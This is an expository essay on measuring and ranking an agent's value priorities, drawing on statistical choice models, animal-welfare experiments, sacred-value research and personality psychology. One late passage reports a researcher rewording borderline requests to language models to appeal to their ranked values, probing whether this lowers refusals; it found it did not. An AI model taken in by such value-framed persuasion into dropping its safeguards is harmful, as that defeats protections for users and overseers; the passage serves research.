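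A single choice can refute a claim of absolute priority. The official's decision to disclose at a gain of 10 and a loss of 4 refutes the claim that she never trades privacy for health. Her refusal at a gain of 3 and a loss of 6 refutes the opposite claim, that she always puts health first. These two decisions rule out both lexicographic orderings for the epidemic, but the observer can't yet tell whether she uses weights or a cruder rule, such as ignoring health gains below some minimum.

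No choice could prove an absolute priority in the same way. If she refused to send a record with a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 1, the observer would learn only that her ratio was below 0.001. To conclude that no gain would persuade her, he would have to assume that she would also refuse every larger gain.

The refutation also assumes that she knew the file carried the patient's name and meant to send it. Whether it succeeds depends on what the original claim covered. If she said that she would never, under any circumstances, disclose a record against a patient's wishes, then one such disclosure in an epidemic refutes her. If she was speaking only of ordinary times, the disclosure is no evidence against her unless the observer also assumes that a priority which gives way in an epidemic was never absolute at other times.

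## Measuring priorities by making values compete

Ten values form 45 pairs, and the official may not always settle a conflict between the same two values in the same way. An observer who wants to rank all ten needs a method that combines many conflicts and tolerates some inconsistency. The simplest methods count how often each value wins.

### From win rates to an ordering

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for ranking things from comparisons of two at a time. Applied to values, it gives each value *i* a positive strength *s*(*i*) and assumes that

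P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*(*i*) / (*s*(*i*) + *s*(*j*))

The odds that one value beats another are therefore the ratio of their strengths. Suppose each of the official's files is a conflict between two of three values, health, privacy and fairness between patients, and each pair comes up equally often. Health beats privacy in 75 per cent of conflicts, or by 3 to 1, and privacy beats fairness in 67 per cent, or by 2 to 1. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit both figures, as do 12, 4 and 2, because only the ratios matter. The model then predicts that health will beat fairness by 6 to 1, or in 86 per cent of conflicts. The observer can check this against files he hasn't used yet.

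The prediction can fail badly, as in the second record below.

| Conflict | Orderly record | Model's fit | Record with a cycle | Model's fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health beats privacy | 75% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Privacy beats fairness | 67% | 67% | 70% | 50% |
| Health beats fairness | 86% | 86% | 30% | 50% |

In the second record, health usually beats privacy, privacy usually beats fairness, and fairness usually beats health. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle. Each value wins half of its conflicts overall, so the best fit gives all three the same strength. An official who tossed a coin would get the same fit, although anyone who knew the second official's habits could predict 70 per cent of her decisions. An observer can't see this difference in the fitted ranking alone, so he should also compare each win rate with the one the model implies.

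A cycle may reflect differences in context rather than confusion on her part. For example, most conflicts between health and privacy may have come up in epidemics, and most conflicts between fairness and health when she was allocating appointments. The model assumes that context makes no difference, and when this is false, its results can mislead even if there is no cycle. If health beats privacy in 90 per cent of conflicts during epidemics and 30 per cent in ordinary times, pooling equal numbers of each gives 60 per cent. This looks like a mild priority for health, which she doesn't have in either context. Tim, a researcher who has used the model to rank the values of language models, warns that their preferences may depend on context and may also contain cycles.

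The strengths also depend on which conflicts the observer collected, because the formula doesn't account for the amounts at stake. If the files mostly involved large gains for health and small losses of privacy, health would win often even if the official cared more about privacy.

### Exchange rates

*Conjoint analysis* does include the amounts. Market researchers use it to find out what customers will pay for each feature of a product, by showing them options that differ in several attributes at once. For the official, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

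1. Describe each request by the number of people it would protect, the number of sensitive details it would reveal and the hours of work it would take.
2. Vary all three attributes independently across a series of imaginary requests, and ask her which ones she would grant.
3. Find the weights that best predict her answers, usually by assuming that the probability of granting a request is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*)), where *U* is the weighted sum of its attributes.
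4. Divide one weight by another to get an exchange rate.

Suppose the weights are 0.2 for each person protected, −0.6 for each detail revealed and −0.1 for each hour of work. Revealing one more detail then matters as much to her as protecting three people or working six hours.

Real files would seldom allow this calculation. If every request that protects many people also reveals many details, no amount of data will separate the two weights. The experimenter can invent requests in which the two vary separately, but the number of possible requests grows quickly. Three attributes at four levels each, in two contexts, give 128 requests. Designers therefore show each respondent a small selection. To do this, they must often assume that the attributes don't interact, meaning that the effect of one doesn't depend on the level of another.

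That assumption is convenient in market research on telephones, but a conditional ordering of values is an interaction. If the official gives health more weight during an epidemic, the effect of protecting one more person depends on whether there is an epidemic. A design that rules out interactions will assign her a single exchange rate whether or not she has one. The analyst can't correct this afterwards, because the official never saw the requests that would have revealed the difference. A study of whether priorities change with context has to include those requests from the start.

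Daniel McFadden, an economist who developed much of the statistical theory for such models, tested one on San Francisco commuters. Before the BART railway opened, he and his colleagues estimated how commuters traded off time against money, and used the results to predict how many would take it. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, McFadden reported that the model predicted 6.3 per cent of commuters and the official forecast 15 per cent, while the actual figure was 6.2 per cent. The commuters' exchange rates had carried over to an option none of them had used. But they were choosing how to get to work both before and after, so the test provides little evidence about whether exchange rates stay the same when the role or stakes change.

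### Raising the amount

An exchange rate makes sense only if the ordering is compensatory, meaning that enough health makes up for any loss of privacy. The observer can test this by holding the loss constant and raising the gain. If releasing a record would reveal one detail and protect one person, then ten, then a hundred, an official with an exchange rate of three people per detail should refuse at one and agree at ten. An official who refuses even at a thousand might still agree at a higher number, so the refusal wouldn't prove that privacy always comes first.

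Shrinking the loss at the same time also helps. If someone refuses to reveal even which half of a city a patient lives in to protect a thousand people, the refusal is much harder to explain as a trade between privacy and safety at any exchange rate. The observer should also repeat the test many times, because an official who would disclose one such record in twenty still has about a 5 per cent chance of refusing sixty in a row.

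The official could also refuse every time without having a lexicographic ordering. She might not care about health at all. The observer can test this by offering two ways of sending the file that reveal the same details, one of which protects more people. An official who ranks health second will choose that one, whereas an official who doesn't care about health has no reason to. She might also be taking a shortcut, since a tired respondent who reads a request described by eight attributes may look only at the one about privacy. If she starts to weigh health when the description is shorter, she had been ignoring it because the question was difficult.

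The statistical model is little help when an official always follows a single attribute. A larger weight on that attribute always fits her answers slightly better, so the estimate has no finite value. Software may still report a very large number, which a reader could mistake for a measured exchange rate.

### Weak preference and noisy choice

Suppose the official favours health in 73 per cent of one kind of conflict. She might have a moderate preference for health, or a strong one that she applies less reliably. In the usual model, the probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−*kd*)), where *d* is how much better it is to her and *k* is how reliably she acts on the difference. This is 73 per cent if *d* and *k* are both 1, and also if *d* is 2 and *k* is 0.5. As with beliefs and values, the observer can learn only the product of *d* and *k* from these choices. Cao and colleagues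 recovered the scale of an agent's rewards in their theorem only because they assumed that the observer already knew how much the agent varied its actions.

This matters most when he compares contexts. Imagine that an epidemic leaves her priorities unchanged but makes her so rushed that *k* halves. A win rate of 75 per cent for health over privacy would drop to 63 per cent, and she would wrongly seem to care less about health. Her exchange rate would stay the same, because the weights of 0.2 and −0.6 would become 0.1 and −0.3, and one detail would still count as much as three people. Exchange rates are therefore safer than win rates for comparing contexts. They can still be misleading if haste affects one attribute more than another, such as if she starts misreading the number of people but not the list of details.

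Some kinds of noise are easier to detect. Suppose an official strongly favours health but decides 54 per cent of the files by tossing a coin, without reading them. She will favour health in 73 per cent of cases, the same as an official who reads every file but has a weak preference. If the observer triples the stakes, the official with the weak preference should favour health about 95 per cent of the time, while the one who tosses coins will stay at 73. The official who tosses coins will also fail about 27 per cent of attention checks, such as files for which an anonymous version would do just as well as a named one.

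### What hens and mink will pay

An animal can't say what it values or read a description of a request, so experimenters have to build the conflict into its surroundings. The biologist Marian Dawkins began with simple preference tests on hens. *Do hens suffer in battery cages* (Dawkins, 1977) reports that hens with continuous access to a battery cage and a large pen showed no preference between them. When she made them choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run, they clearly preferred the run, but their previous experience strongly influenced the choice.

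A preference of this kind doesn't show how much the run matters to the hen. A hen that steps into the run because it is slightly nicer looks the same as one that would go without food to get there. Dawkins therefore tested the run against food and the company of other hens. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978), she made cage size compete with flooring. The hens preferred large cages to small ones and grass floors to wire, but when they had to choose between a small cage with grass and a large one with wire, they entered the small one. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (1981), she found that hens would even enter cages in which they could hardly turn around if that let them reach loose litter.

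So for those cages, flooring had priority over space. But the hens may not have minded losing the space much, so their choice doesn't show that they would give up much else for litter. Dawkins later made them choose between litter and food at different levels of hunger, and in a separate experiment varied how much time they had. She found no evidence that they treated litter as a necessity, although she called the results preliminary.

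In *From an animal's point of view* (1990), Dawkins argued that experimenters should measure how persistently an animal tries to reach or escape something as doing so takes more effort. She borrowed the idea of *elasticity* from economics. Suppose an animal visits a food bowl and a toy 40 times a day each, so a preference test at this level of effort would rank them equally. When each visit takes twice the effort, the animal still visits the food 36 times but the toy only 10 times. Its demand for food is inelastic, which Dawkins took as a sign that it would suffer without food.

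*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), by Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough, used several such measures at once. According to the manuscript, titled *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, the researchers gave eight males and eight females each a standard farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six of these each held something different: a pool of water 20 centimetres deep, a raised platform, an alternative nest, new objects every day, toys to chew or a plastic tunnel. The seventh was empty, which showed how hard the mink would work just for more room. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push through a door, which the researchers loaded with weights from zero to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight for seven days.

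The pool came first on all four measures. The mink spent the most total effort on reaching it, and they pushed a heavier door to get to it than to anything else. Economists call this maximum the *reservation price*. Visits to the pool also fell least as the door got heavier, and the pool had the largest *consumer surplus*, which is the area under the curve of visits against door weight. This agreement is useful because the measures can disagree. A mink might push the heaviest door to reach a nest once a day and otherwise ignore it, which would give the nest a high reservation price but a low total effort.

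The researchers then blocked access to one thing at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of 14 of the mink. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when they withheld food and by 34 per cent when they closed off the pool, but it didn't rise when they closed the alternative nest or the empty compartment. The manuscript describes the responses to losing food and losing the pool as indistinguishable, but it gives a test statistic of 2.47 for the difference, and in a paired comparison of 14 animals anything above about 2.16 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Either the number or the conclusion seems to be a mistake, though the pool's rank among the compartments doesn't depend on this comparison.

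Measuring priorities by making access harder has its own difficulties. Cooper and Mason found in 2000 that mink reschedule their behaviour when a resource is harder to reach. If a mink makes half as many visits but stays twice as long, counting visits will understate how much it wants the pool. Researchers have also argued over whether the comparison with shoppers is sound, and *Operant animal welfare*, a review of such experiments, describes the debate as extensive and vigorous.

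Later work confirmed the finding about mink but made it harder to interpret. Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017), in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, report that experiments in which mink work for access consistently show a high value for swimming water, while other kinds of study suggest otherwise. In a review, Vinke (2008) notes that some mink never use a pool and that taking a pool away can cause short-term stress, and concludes that swimming is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation rather than an innate need. On that view, Mason and colleagues measured a real priority, but their mink may have acquired it because the experiment included a pool. A farmed mink that had never seen deep water might not have it.

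Priorities can also change within a single day. Hens push harder on a door to reach a nest box as laying time approaches. An experimenter could therefore rank the nest high from trials run just before laying and low from trials run in the afternoon, and both rankings would be correct for the hours tested.

### Leaving shelter for food or to escape a shock

Balasko and Cabanac's *Behavior of juvenile lizards (Iguana iguana) in a conflict* (1998) tested how young green iguanas weigh taste against warmth. The iguanas had a warm refuge with enough ordinary food that they didn't need to leave it to survive, but they had to cross into a cold area to reach lettuce, which they liked better. They traded the taste of the lettuce off against the cold, making the trip less readily when it was colder.

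Michel Cabanac explained such behaviour by proposing that animals compare warmth, food and other goods by how much pleasure each gives. The trade-off doesn't prove that they do. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) points out that pleasure could explain the choices without every choice involving conscious pleasure. The philosopher Simon Brown doubts that even people compare everything on a single scale of feeling, and suggests that pain may instead capture attention and make genuine trade-offs harder. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends the idea of a common scale, arguing that an animal may have used one while learning its habits even if it calculates nothing when it chooses. An exchange rate between lettuce and cold describes what the iguana does under any of these accounts, which is enough for someone who only wants to know its priorities.

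Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one without another to move into. Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells, starting at a low voltage and raising it every two seconds. Elwood (2025) reports in *Changing priorities about protective shelters* that crabs in a preferred kind of shell left at 17.7 volts on average, and crabs in a less popular kind left at 14.99. The kind of shell did not affect the voltage at which they first flinched, according to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*. Flinching therefore looks like a reflex, while leaving depends on which shell the crab would give up.

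The difference of 2.7 volts only roughly measures how much more crabs will put up with to keep the better shell. Crabs that stayed in their shells until a higher voltage had also received more shocks, so the difference reflects the whole series of shocks and not just the voltage of the last one. Each crab was also tested in only one kind of shell, so the averages show that crabs in general will put up with more for the better shell, but not how much more any particular crab would.

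In Elwood and Appel's second experiment, some crabs received ten 8-volt shocks, 20 seconds apart, and the others received none. Far fewer crabs left their shells than in the first experiment, but again more left the less popular shells. The researchers then offered the crabs that had stayed a new shell of the same kind. Crabs that had received shocks approached it sooner, inspected it less and were more likely to move in than crabs that hadn't. A third experiment found similar changes a day later. A crab's priorities may therefore change even if its behavior doesn't show it until another shell is available.

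Another experiment added the smell of a predator to the water and raised the voltage to a maximum of 25. Only 41 per cent of the crabs left their shells, compared with 80 per cent when the smell came from another source and 95 per cent when there was none. The crabs that left did so at about the same voltage in all three groups. An analyst who looked only at those crabs would conclude that the predator made no difference, because the crabs that would have needed the highest voltage to leave stayed in their shells. The threat of a predator may not explain the whole effect, however, since a highly concentrated non-predator smell also kept crabs in their shells.

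Most of this research, and most of the recent criticism of it, concerns whether crustaceans feel pain. One dispute is about the trade-off itself. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons, Elisabetta Versace and colleagues reported that bumblebees put up with heat for sweeter sugar solution. Read and Nityananda reanalysed the data in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees* and found no support for that conclusion. The original researchers have replied that the effect is sound and that the criticism doesn't explain it, so someone else needs to replicate the result.

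The neurobiologist Björn Brembs raises a broader problem. The nematode worm *C. elegans* appears to weigh hunger against the danger of drying out, but a single inhibitory connection between nerve cells produces this "trade-off". *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worm, which has only 302 neurons, also chooses its food as if maximising utility. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience*, respond to such criticisms by arguing that it matters what kind of trade-off an animal makes and how its nervous system produces it.

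The worm's preferences predict what it will do, but they would be values only if the worm treated moisture or food as a reason, and nothing suggests that it does.

### When the answer is a refusal

People can also decline to choose. Analysts often discard such answers or use a forced choice to prevent them, and either can change the result. Suppose the official sends 40 files out of 100 for the sake of health, withholds 20 for the sake of privacy, and refuses to decide on the other 40, saying she should not have been asked. If the refusals are excluded, she favours health in 67 per cent of cases. But the files she refuses to decide on are not sent either, so in practice only 40 per cent of all the files are sent.

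The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied why people refuse to make some trade-offs. He called a value *sacred* if a community treats it as infinitely important and considers it wrong even to compare it with ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

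In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant. In one version, the hospital could spend the money for the transplant on other needs. In another, saving the boy meant that a different child would die. Participants thought better of the administrator for agonising over the choice between two children. When the choice was between a child and money, they thought worse of him the longer he took, even if he saved the child.

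An official who knows that others will judge her for hesitating has a reason to refuse at once, whatever her exchange rate. Her refusal may be a social signal that she can be trusted with patients' secrets. If so, she should refuse less often when she answers anonymously. Tetlock's results don't show that refusals are only signals, though. Participants who had merely contemplated taboo trade-offs also showed what he called moral cleansing, such as greater willingness to support organ donation, which suggests that the thought itself troubled them.

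If the refusal instead expresses an absolute priority, people should still refuse in private and when the offer is very favourable. Often they don't refuse the very favourable offer. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people who had said they would never trade away some value to think of counterexamples, or to consider a small chance of a small loss in return for a large benefit. Many then allowed exceptions, probably because they had meant "never" to cover only the cases that came to mind.

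A better offer sometimes strengthens a refusal. In 2005, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers about a peace deal that would require giving up most of the West Bank and Gaza. Some settlers believed giving up land was never permissible. Adding a billion dollars a year for a hundred years to the deal made these settlers angrier and more supportive of violence against it. Adding a painful concession by the Palestinians on one of their own sacred values reduced both the settlers' anger and their support for violence.

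Neither kind of ordering predicts this if money simply counts as something good. The money should make the deal more attractive under a compensatory ordering, and at worst make no difference under a lexicographic one. The offer apparently made the settlers think they were being asked to sell the land rather than make peace. Raising the amount is therefore a poor test of absolute priority when the payment itself is offensive. The observer has to raise something the agent could decently accept, such as the number of lives a decision would save.

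The official may also be rejecting the question. She might think that the file could go out without the patient's name, that someone should ask the patient first, or that the decision isn't hers to make. A researcher can test this by adding the missing option or fact. If she then chooses readily, her refusal didn't reflect a gap in her priorities, and forcing her to answer the original question would have produced a ranking of two options she had good reason to reject. If she still refuses, she may be unable to compare the options. In that case, she should also hesitate when both options protect privacy but sacrifice different people's health, because her hesitation doesn't come from an absolute rule.

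Refusals can follow a rule that the ranking of values doesn't capture. Tim wrote ten borderline requests to language models, reworded them to appeal to values that each model had ranked highly, and added requests generated by a model. Overall, the rewording didn't make the models refuse less. He suggests that training had given them something like hard rules that override their other priorities. But a high-ranking value such as academic excellence may have had no bearing on whether to help with an insult, in which case the requests never made it compete with the reason for refusing.

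## Whether people's priorities carry over between situations

An observer who has measured the official's exchange rate between health and privacy during an epidemic can use it in ordinary times only if it stays the same or changes in a way he can predict. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied how far people's conduct carries over between situations. Some of the first large studies were about cheating by children.

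### Honest in one task and not in the next

For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren seemingly safe chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one task, the researchers secretly recorded the children's answers to a school test, then returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own work. Changed answers showed cheating. In another, the children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and very good scores showed that they had peeped. The children also reported their own results in athletic contests and worked on puzzles that came with coins they could pocket. Later, the researchers asked the children whether they had cheated.

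Hartshorne and May found that children's honesty in one kind of task correlated with their honesty in another at a little over 0.2 on average. If half the children cheat in each of two tasks, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60 per cent of those who cheat in the first also cheat in the second, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't. Children who used an answer key to cheat on one test were much more likely to do the same on a similar test months later. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of habits tied to particular situations. Roger Burton reanalysed their data in 1963 and found somewhat more consistency across tasks, but not enough to predict a child's honesty in one task well from their honesty in another.

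The children may have had a stable ordering of values despite the low correlations. Each task put honesty in conflict with something else, which differed from task to task. A boy who exaggerates his long jump but marks his arithmetic honestly may value honesty equally in both cases and care more about sport than arithmetic. Hartshorne and May recorded whether each child acted honestly, but not how much the child had at stake.

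Similar results accumulated for other traits. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at meals. Across 21 situations related to how outgoing the boys were, the average correlation was about 0.14. According to Mischel's *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004), the low correlation shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to switch to social psychology.

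Walter Mischel had reviewed such findings in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and argued that correlations between behaviour in different situations rarely exceeded about 0.3, so behaviour in one situation accounted for less than a tenth of the variation between people in another. Many psychologists took him to mean that situations determine what people do and that personality hardly matters. Mischel rejected that reading, because he thought people were consistent but researchers had looked for the wrong kind of consistency.

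### What averages predict and what they hide

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single occasion is a poor measure of a person. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the averages were far more stable than behaviour on single days. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, studied 3,512 occasions from the lives of 42 people and also found that averages were highly consistent, although single responses rarely were.

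A formula from the early twentieth century explains why. If behaviour in any two situations has a correlation of *r*, the average over *k* situations has a correlation with the average over another *k* comparable situations of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Newcomb's figure of 0.14 is the average correlation between boys' outgoing behavior in one situation and in another. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.77 between averages over two sets of 21 situations. A boy who was more outgoing than most across the first 21 situations would therefore very probably be more outgoing than most across 21 new ones.

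This doesn't mean Newcomb could have predicted what the boy would do in the next situation. Under the same assumptions, average behaviour over 21 situations correlates only about 0.33 with behaviour in a single further situation, and averaging over more situations can't raise the correlation above 0.37. People do differ reliably on the whole, as Epstein held, but Mischel was right that this is little help in predicting what someone will do on any one occasion. An observer would have the same difficulty predicting what the official will do about measles in one school.

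Averaging also hides priorities that change with the situation. Mischel imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies those he has power over and is friendly to those with power over him, while the other does the reverse. Similarly, one official might put health first in 80 per cent of conflicts during epidemics and 20 per cent in ordinary times, and another might do the opposite. If each handles the same number of conflicts in both periods, both average 50 per cent, as would an official who tossed a coin. Observing more conflicts would make the averages more precise but would not distinguish the three officials.

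### The summer camp

To test whether such patterns are real, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright ran a study at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe the study and the theory they built on it.

Earlier researchers had usually classified situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or an arithmetic test. A pattern tied to woodworking lessons predicts nothing outside woodworking lessons, whereas someone can tease a child anywhere. The researchers therefore asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features stood out: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was a child or an adult. The researchers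 settled on five situations:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child;
- an adult warned the child;
- an adult punished the child by excluding him or her from the group for a while;
- another child made a friendly approach;
- an adult praised the child.

Over six weeks, observers watched each child for 167 hours on average. For each of five situations, the researchers calculated how far a child's rate of, say, verbal aggression was above or below the norm for that situation. This adjusted for the fact that teasing makes almost every child angrier than praise does. They then divided each child's encounters into two sets and correlated the child's five scores in one set with the five in the other. Being equally aggressive everywhere could not raise a child's correlation, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. If the remaining variation across situations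 had been noise, the correlations should have averaged about zero.

One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when another child approached him in a friendly way. His two profiles had a correlation of 0.89. Another child, whose profiles had a correlation of 0.49, was most aggressive relative to the others when a child approached him in a friendly way. Macmillan's textbook figure *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children* shows two children from the study with similar overall verbal aggression but very different triggers. Averages can therefore hide such differences in real children as well as in Mischel's imaginary pair.

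The table gives the average correlation for each kind of behaviour, first for all five situations and then for the three unpleasant ones.

| Behaviour | Five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | No figure | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Physical aggression has no figure for five situations because only one child all summer was physically aggressive when an adult gave praise. All the figures except the last two in the right-hand column are statistically significant. The results for aggression and compliance held even when only unpleasant situations were compared.

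So some of the variation between situations that earlier researchers had treated as error was characteristic of the individual children, though it is harder to judge how much. With only five situations, a correlation of 0.49 in a single child could easily arise by chance, so the evidence comes from the averages over all the children, which are moderate. Epstein's point about averages applies to patterns too, so a longer study might have found them more stable. But both sets of encounters came from one camp in one summer, and the children were there because of their difficulties. Friendly or helpful talk, the behaviour closest to a value such as concern for others, also had the least stable pattern.

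Mischel and Shoda reanalysed data on 63 American college students, whose conscientiousness observers had recorded in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Students who called themselves consistent were no more consistent across these situations than the rest. However, the way their behaviour varied between situations was much more stable over time, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with a trivial one for the other students. Perhaps people who call themselves consistent mean that they do the same thing each time the same situation recurs. If so, an official who calls herself consistent about privacy may be right even though her refusals stop whenever there is an epidemic.

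### From a pattern to an ordering

The camp study supports the idea that people can depend on context in a stable way, which a conditional ordering of values requires. But a child's profile is a list of behaviours, and the same list could come from several sources. Mischel and Shoda's own theory names five kinds of mental process that link situations to behaviour:

- how the person interprets the situation;
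- what he or she expects to happen;
- feelings;
- goals and values;
- skills and plans.

A boy who insults children when they approach him kindly may mistake kindness for mockery, expect a trick, or never have learned what to say. None of these explanations requires him to rank anything above friendship. If a counsellor convinced him that the other children meant well and the insults stopped, his behaviour would have changed without any change in his values.

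The situations at the camp also didn't make values chosen by the researchers compete, so more hours of the same observation would not show how a child ranks his values. A warning from an adult may make a child choose between pride and staying out of trouble, or it may just make him angry. To infer that ranking from the profile, a researcher would have to make the same two values compete in each situation, vary how much of each was at stake, and check what the child believed would happen.

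One part of the method does carry over to values. Before the researchers looked for patterns, they found out which features of a situation mattered to the children. Mischel and Shoda warn that if the features matter only to the researcher, behaviour won't vary meaningfully with them. An observer of the official might learn more by asking her colleagues when she hesitates over a file than by sorting her decisions by office or by month.

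### Whether stated values predict conduct

Schwartz first asks people what they value, then looks at what they do. In a 1996 chapter, he argued that researchers should relate behaviour to a person's whole system of values, since each act serves some values at the expense of others. If one value makes an act more likely, the values opposite it in his circle of values should therefore make that act less likely.

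One of his studies used a game in which students divided money between themselves and an unidentified partner. Those who ranked benevolence (Schwartz's name for concern for people close to oneself) or universalism high cooperated more, and those who ranked power high cooperated less. The strongest correlations were a little under 0.4 in size. Generosity cost the students money, so the game posed a real conflict. The study shows that an abstract ranking helps predict what people will do when values compete, but the ranking leaves most of the differences between them unexplained.

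Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared all ten values with common, recurrent behaviours that express them. The strength of the relation varied a good deal:

| Relation to behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

They suggest that social pressure may explain the differences. Where nearly everyone expects people to help their friends, even those who care little about benevolence do so, and how highly a person ranks it has little effect on whether they help. Few people feel obliged to seek excitement, so those who seek it mostly do so because they want to. A weak correlation between a value and a behaviour may therefore mean that something else governs the behaviour, as the law did for officials who shared records under the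 COVID-19 notices.

Correlations of this kind may also be too high. Many studies ask people about both their values and their behaviour, and *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* notes that values agree better with what people say they do than with what they actually do or what others report, partly because people like to appear consistent. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* adds that the questions about behaviour are often general. Someone who says she values honesty and generally behaves honestly may be describing her self-image both times. The relation between values and specific acts could be weaker than the weak to moderate one that researchers usually find.

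In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues propose that a value is more closely related to behaviour among people who consider it important than among people who don't. They argue that the usual correlation, which mixes the two groups, understates the relation in the first. If they are right, an observer could predict more from the values at the top of the official's list than from those in the middle. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* describes how lack of time, money or options can still lead people to set aside even values that matter to them.

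Pooling many studies gives a steadier estimate. Hurst, Dittmar and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of how materialistic values, such as the pursuit of money and possessions, relate to behaviour that protects the environment. They found a negative correlation of roughly −0.2, about as strong as the correlation between two of Hartshorne and May's tasks.

All these figures compare people with one another. They suggest that someone who ranks universalism higher than her neighbour does is somewhat more likely to act on it. They don't show whether she puts universalism above security when the two conflict, or whether she does so in every context. Even when the correlation is low, a person's priorities may be perfectly regular but depend on conditions that the questionnaire doesn't mention.

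### When the way of asking reverses the order

So far, the variation has come from the teasing, warnings, rules or money that people face. But people sometimes reverse their priorities when only the form of the question changes, which is a more serious difficulty for anyone trying to infer them.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this with gambles in 1971. David Grether and Charles Plott, two economists who doubted the result, later used the following pair:

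| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 35 chances in 36 of gaining $4 | 1 chance in 36 of losing $1 | $3.86 |
| Risky | 11 chances in 36 of gaining $16 | 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50 | $3.85 |

Suppose a woman chooses a safe bet over a risky one. Asked separately for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $3.80 for the safe one and $5 for the risky one. She ranks the bets one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them.

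If she means all three answers, someone could take money from her. She starts with neither bet and buys the risky one for $5, the value she gave it. She swaps it for the safe bet, because she prefers that one. Then she sells the safe bet for $3.80, which leaves her with neither bet and $1.20 poorer.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so carelessness is a poor explanation. Grether and Plott tried to eliminate the effect by paying people according to their decisions and ruling out several other explanations, but it persisted.

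A common explanation is that people weigh the prize and the chance of winning differently in the two tasks, even though the bets and their own circumstances are the same. A price is an amount of money, so when people set one, they start from the $16 prize and don't adjust enough for the low chance of winning it. When they choose between the bets, the chance of winning counts for more.

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic showed in 1988 that the same thing happens when the attributes are closer to values. They described two road-safety programmes. The first would cost $55 million and result in 500 road deaths a year, while the second would cost $12 million and result in 570. About two thirds of the participants asked to choose took the first programme. Others did a *matching* task, in which one of the numbers was missing and they filled it in to make the two programmes equally good. About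 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the first programme.

The first programme prevents 70 more deaths for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 for each death. A person who chooses it puts at least that value on preventing a death. Suppose someone in the matching task writes that the two programmes would be equal if the first cost $30 million. The extra cost would then be $18 million, or about $257,000 for each death, so she should prefer the second programme at the first's actual cost. An observer who relied on choices would conclude that people give lives much more priority over money than an observer who relied on matching would.

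Tversky and his colleagues proposed that the more important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching, because "it saves more lives" is a good enough reason to pick an option, while matching requires people to work out how much of one thing makes up for the other. Choices may therefore exaggerate how close someone's ordering is to lexicographic. Different results from the official's choices and her stated exchange rates don't necessarily mean that either was measured badly.

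These reversals are at least regular. The short rule "lives count for more in choosing than in matching" predicts new answers well. But few people would accept "because you asked me to fill in a number" as a reason for letting 70 more people die. The rule's condition is not one the agent could recognise as a reason, so the rule describes how people answer questions better than it describes what they value.

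### Constructed or discovered

Slovic and others took such reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked, based on whatever the question emphasizes. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the woman's choice or the price she set reveals her real preference between the two bets.

Plott disagreed, although he had helped to confirm the reversals. His *discovered preference hypothesis* of 1996 holds that people have underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to think before they act on them consistently. On this view, people answer an unfamiliar question impulsively at first and more reliably once they have lived with the consequences.

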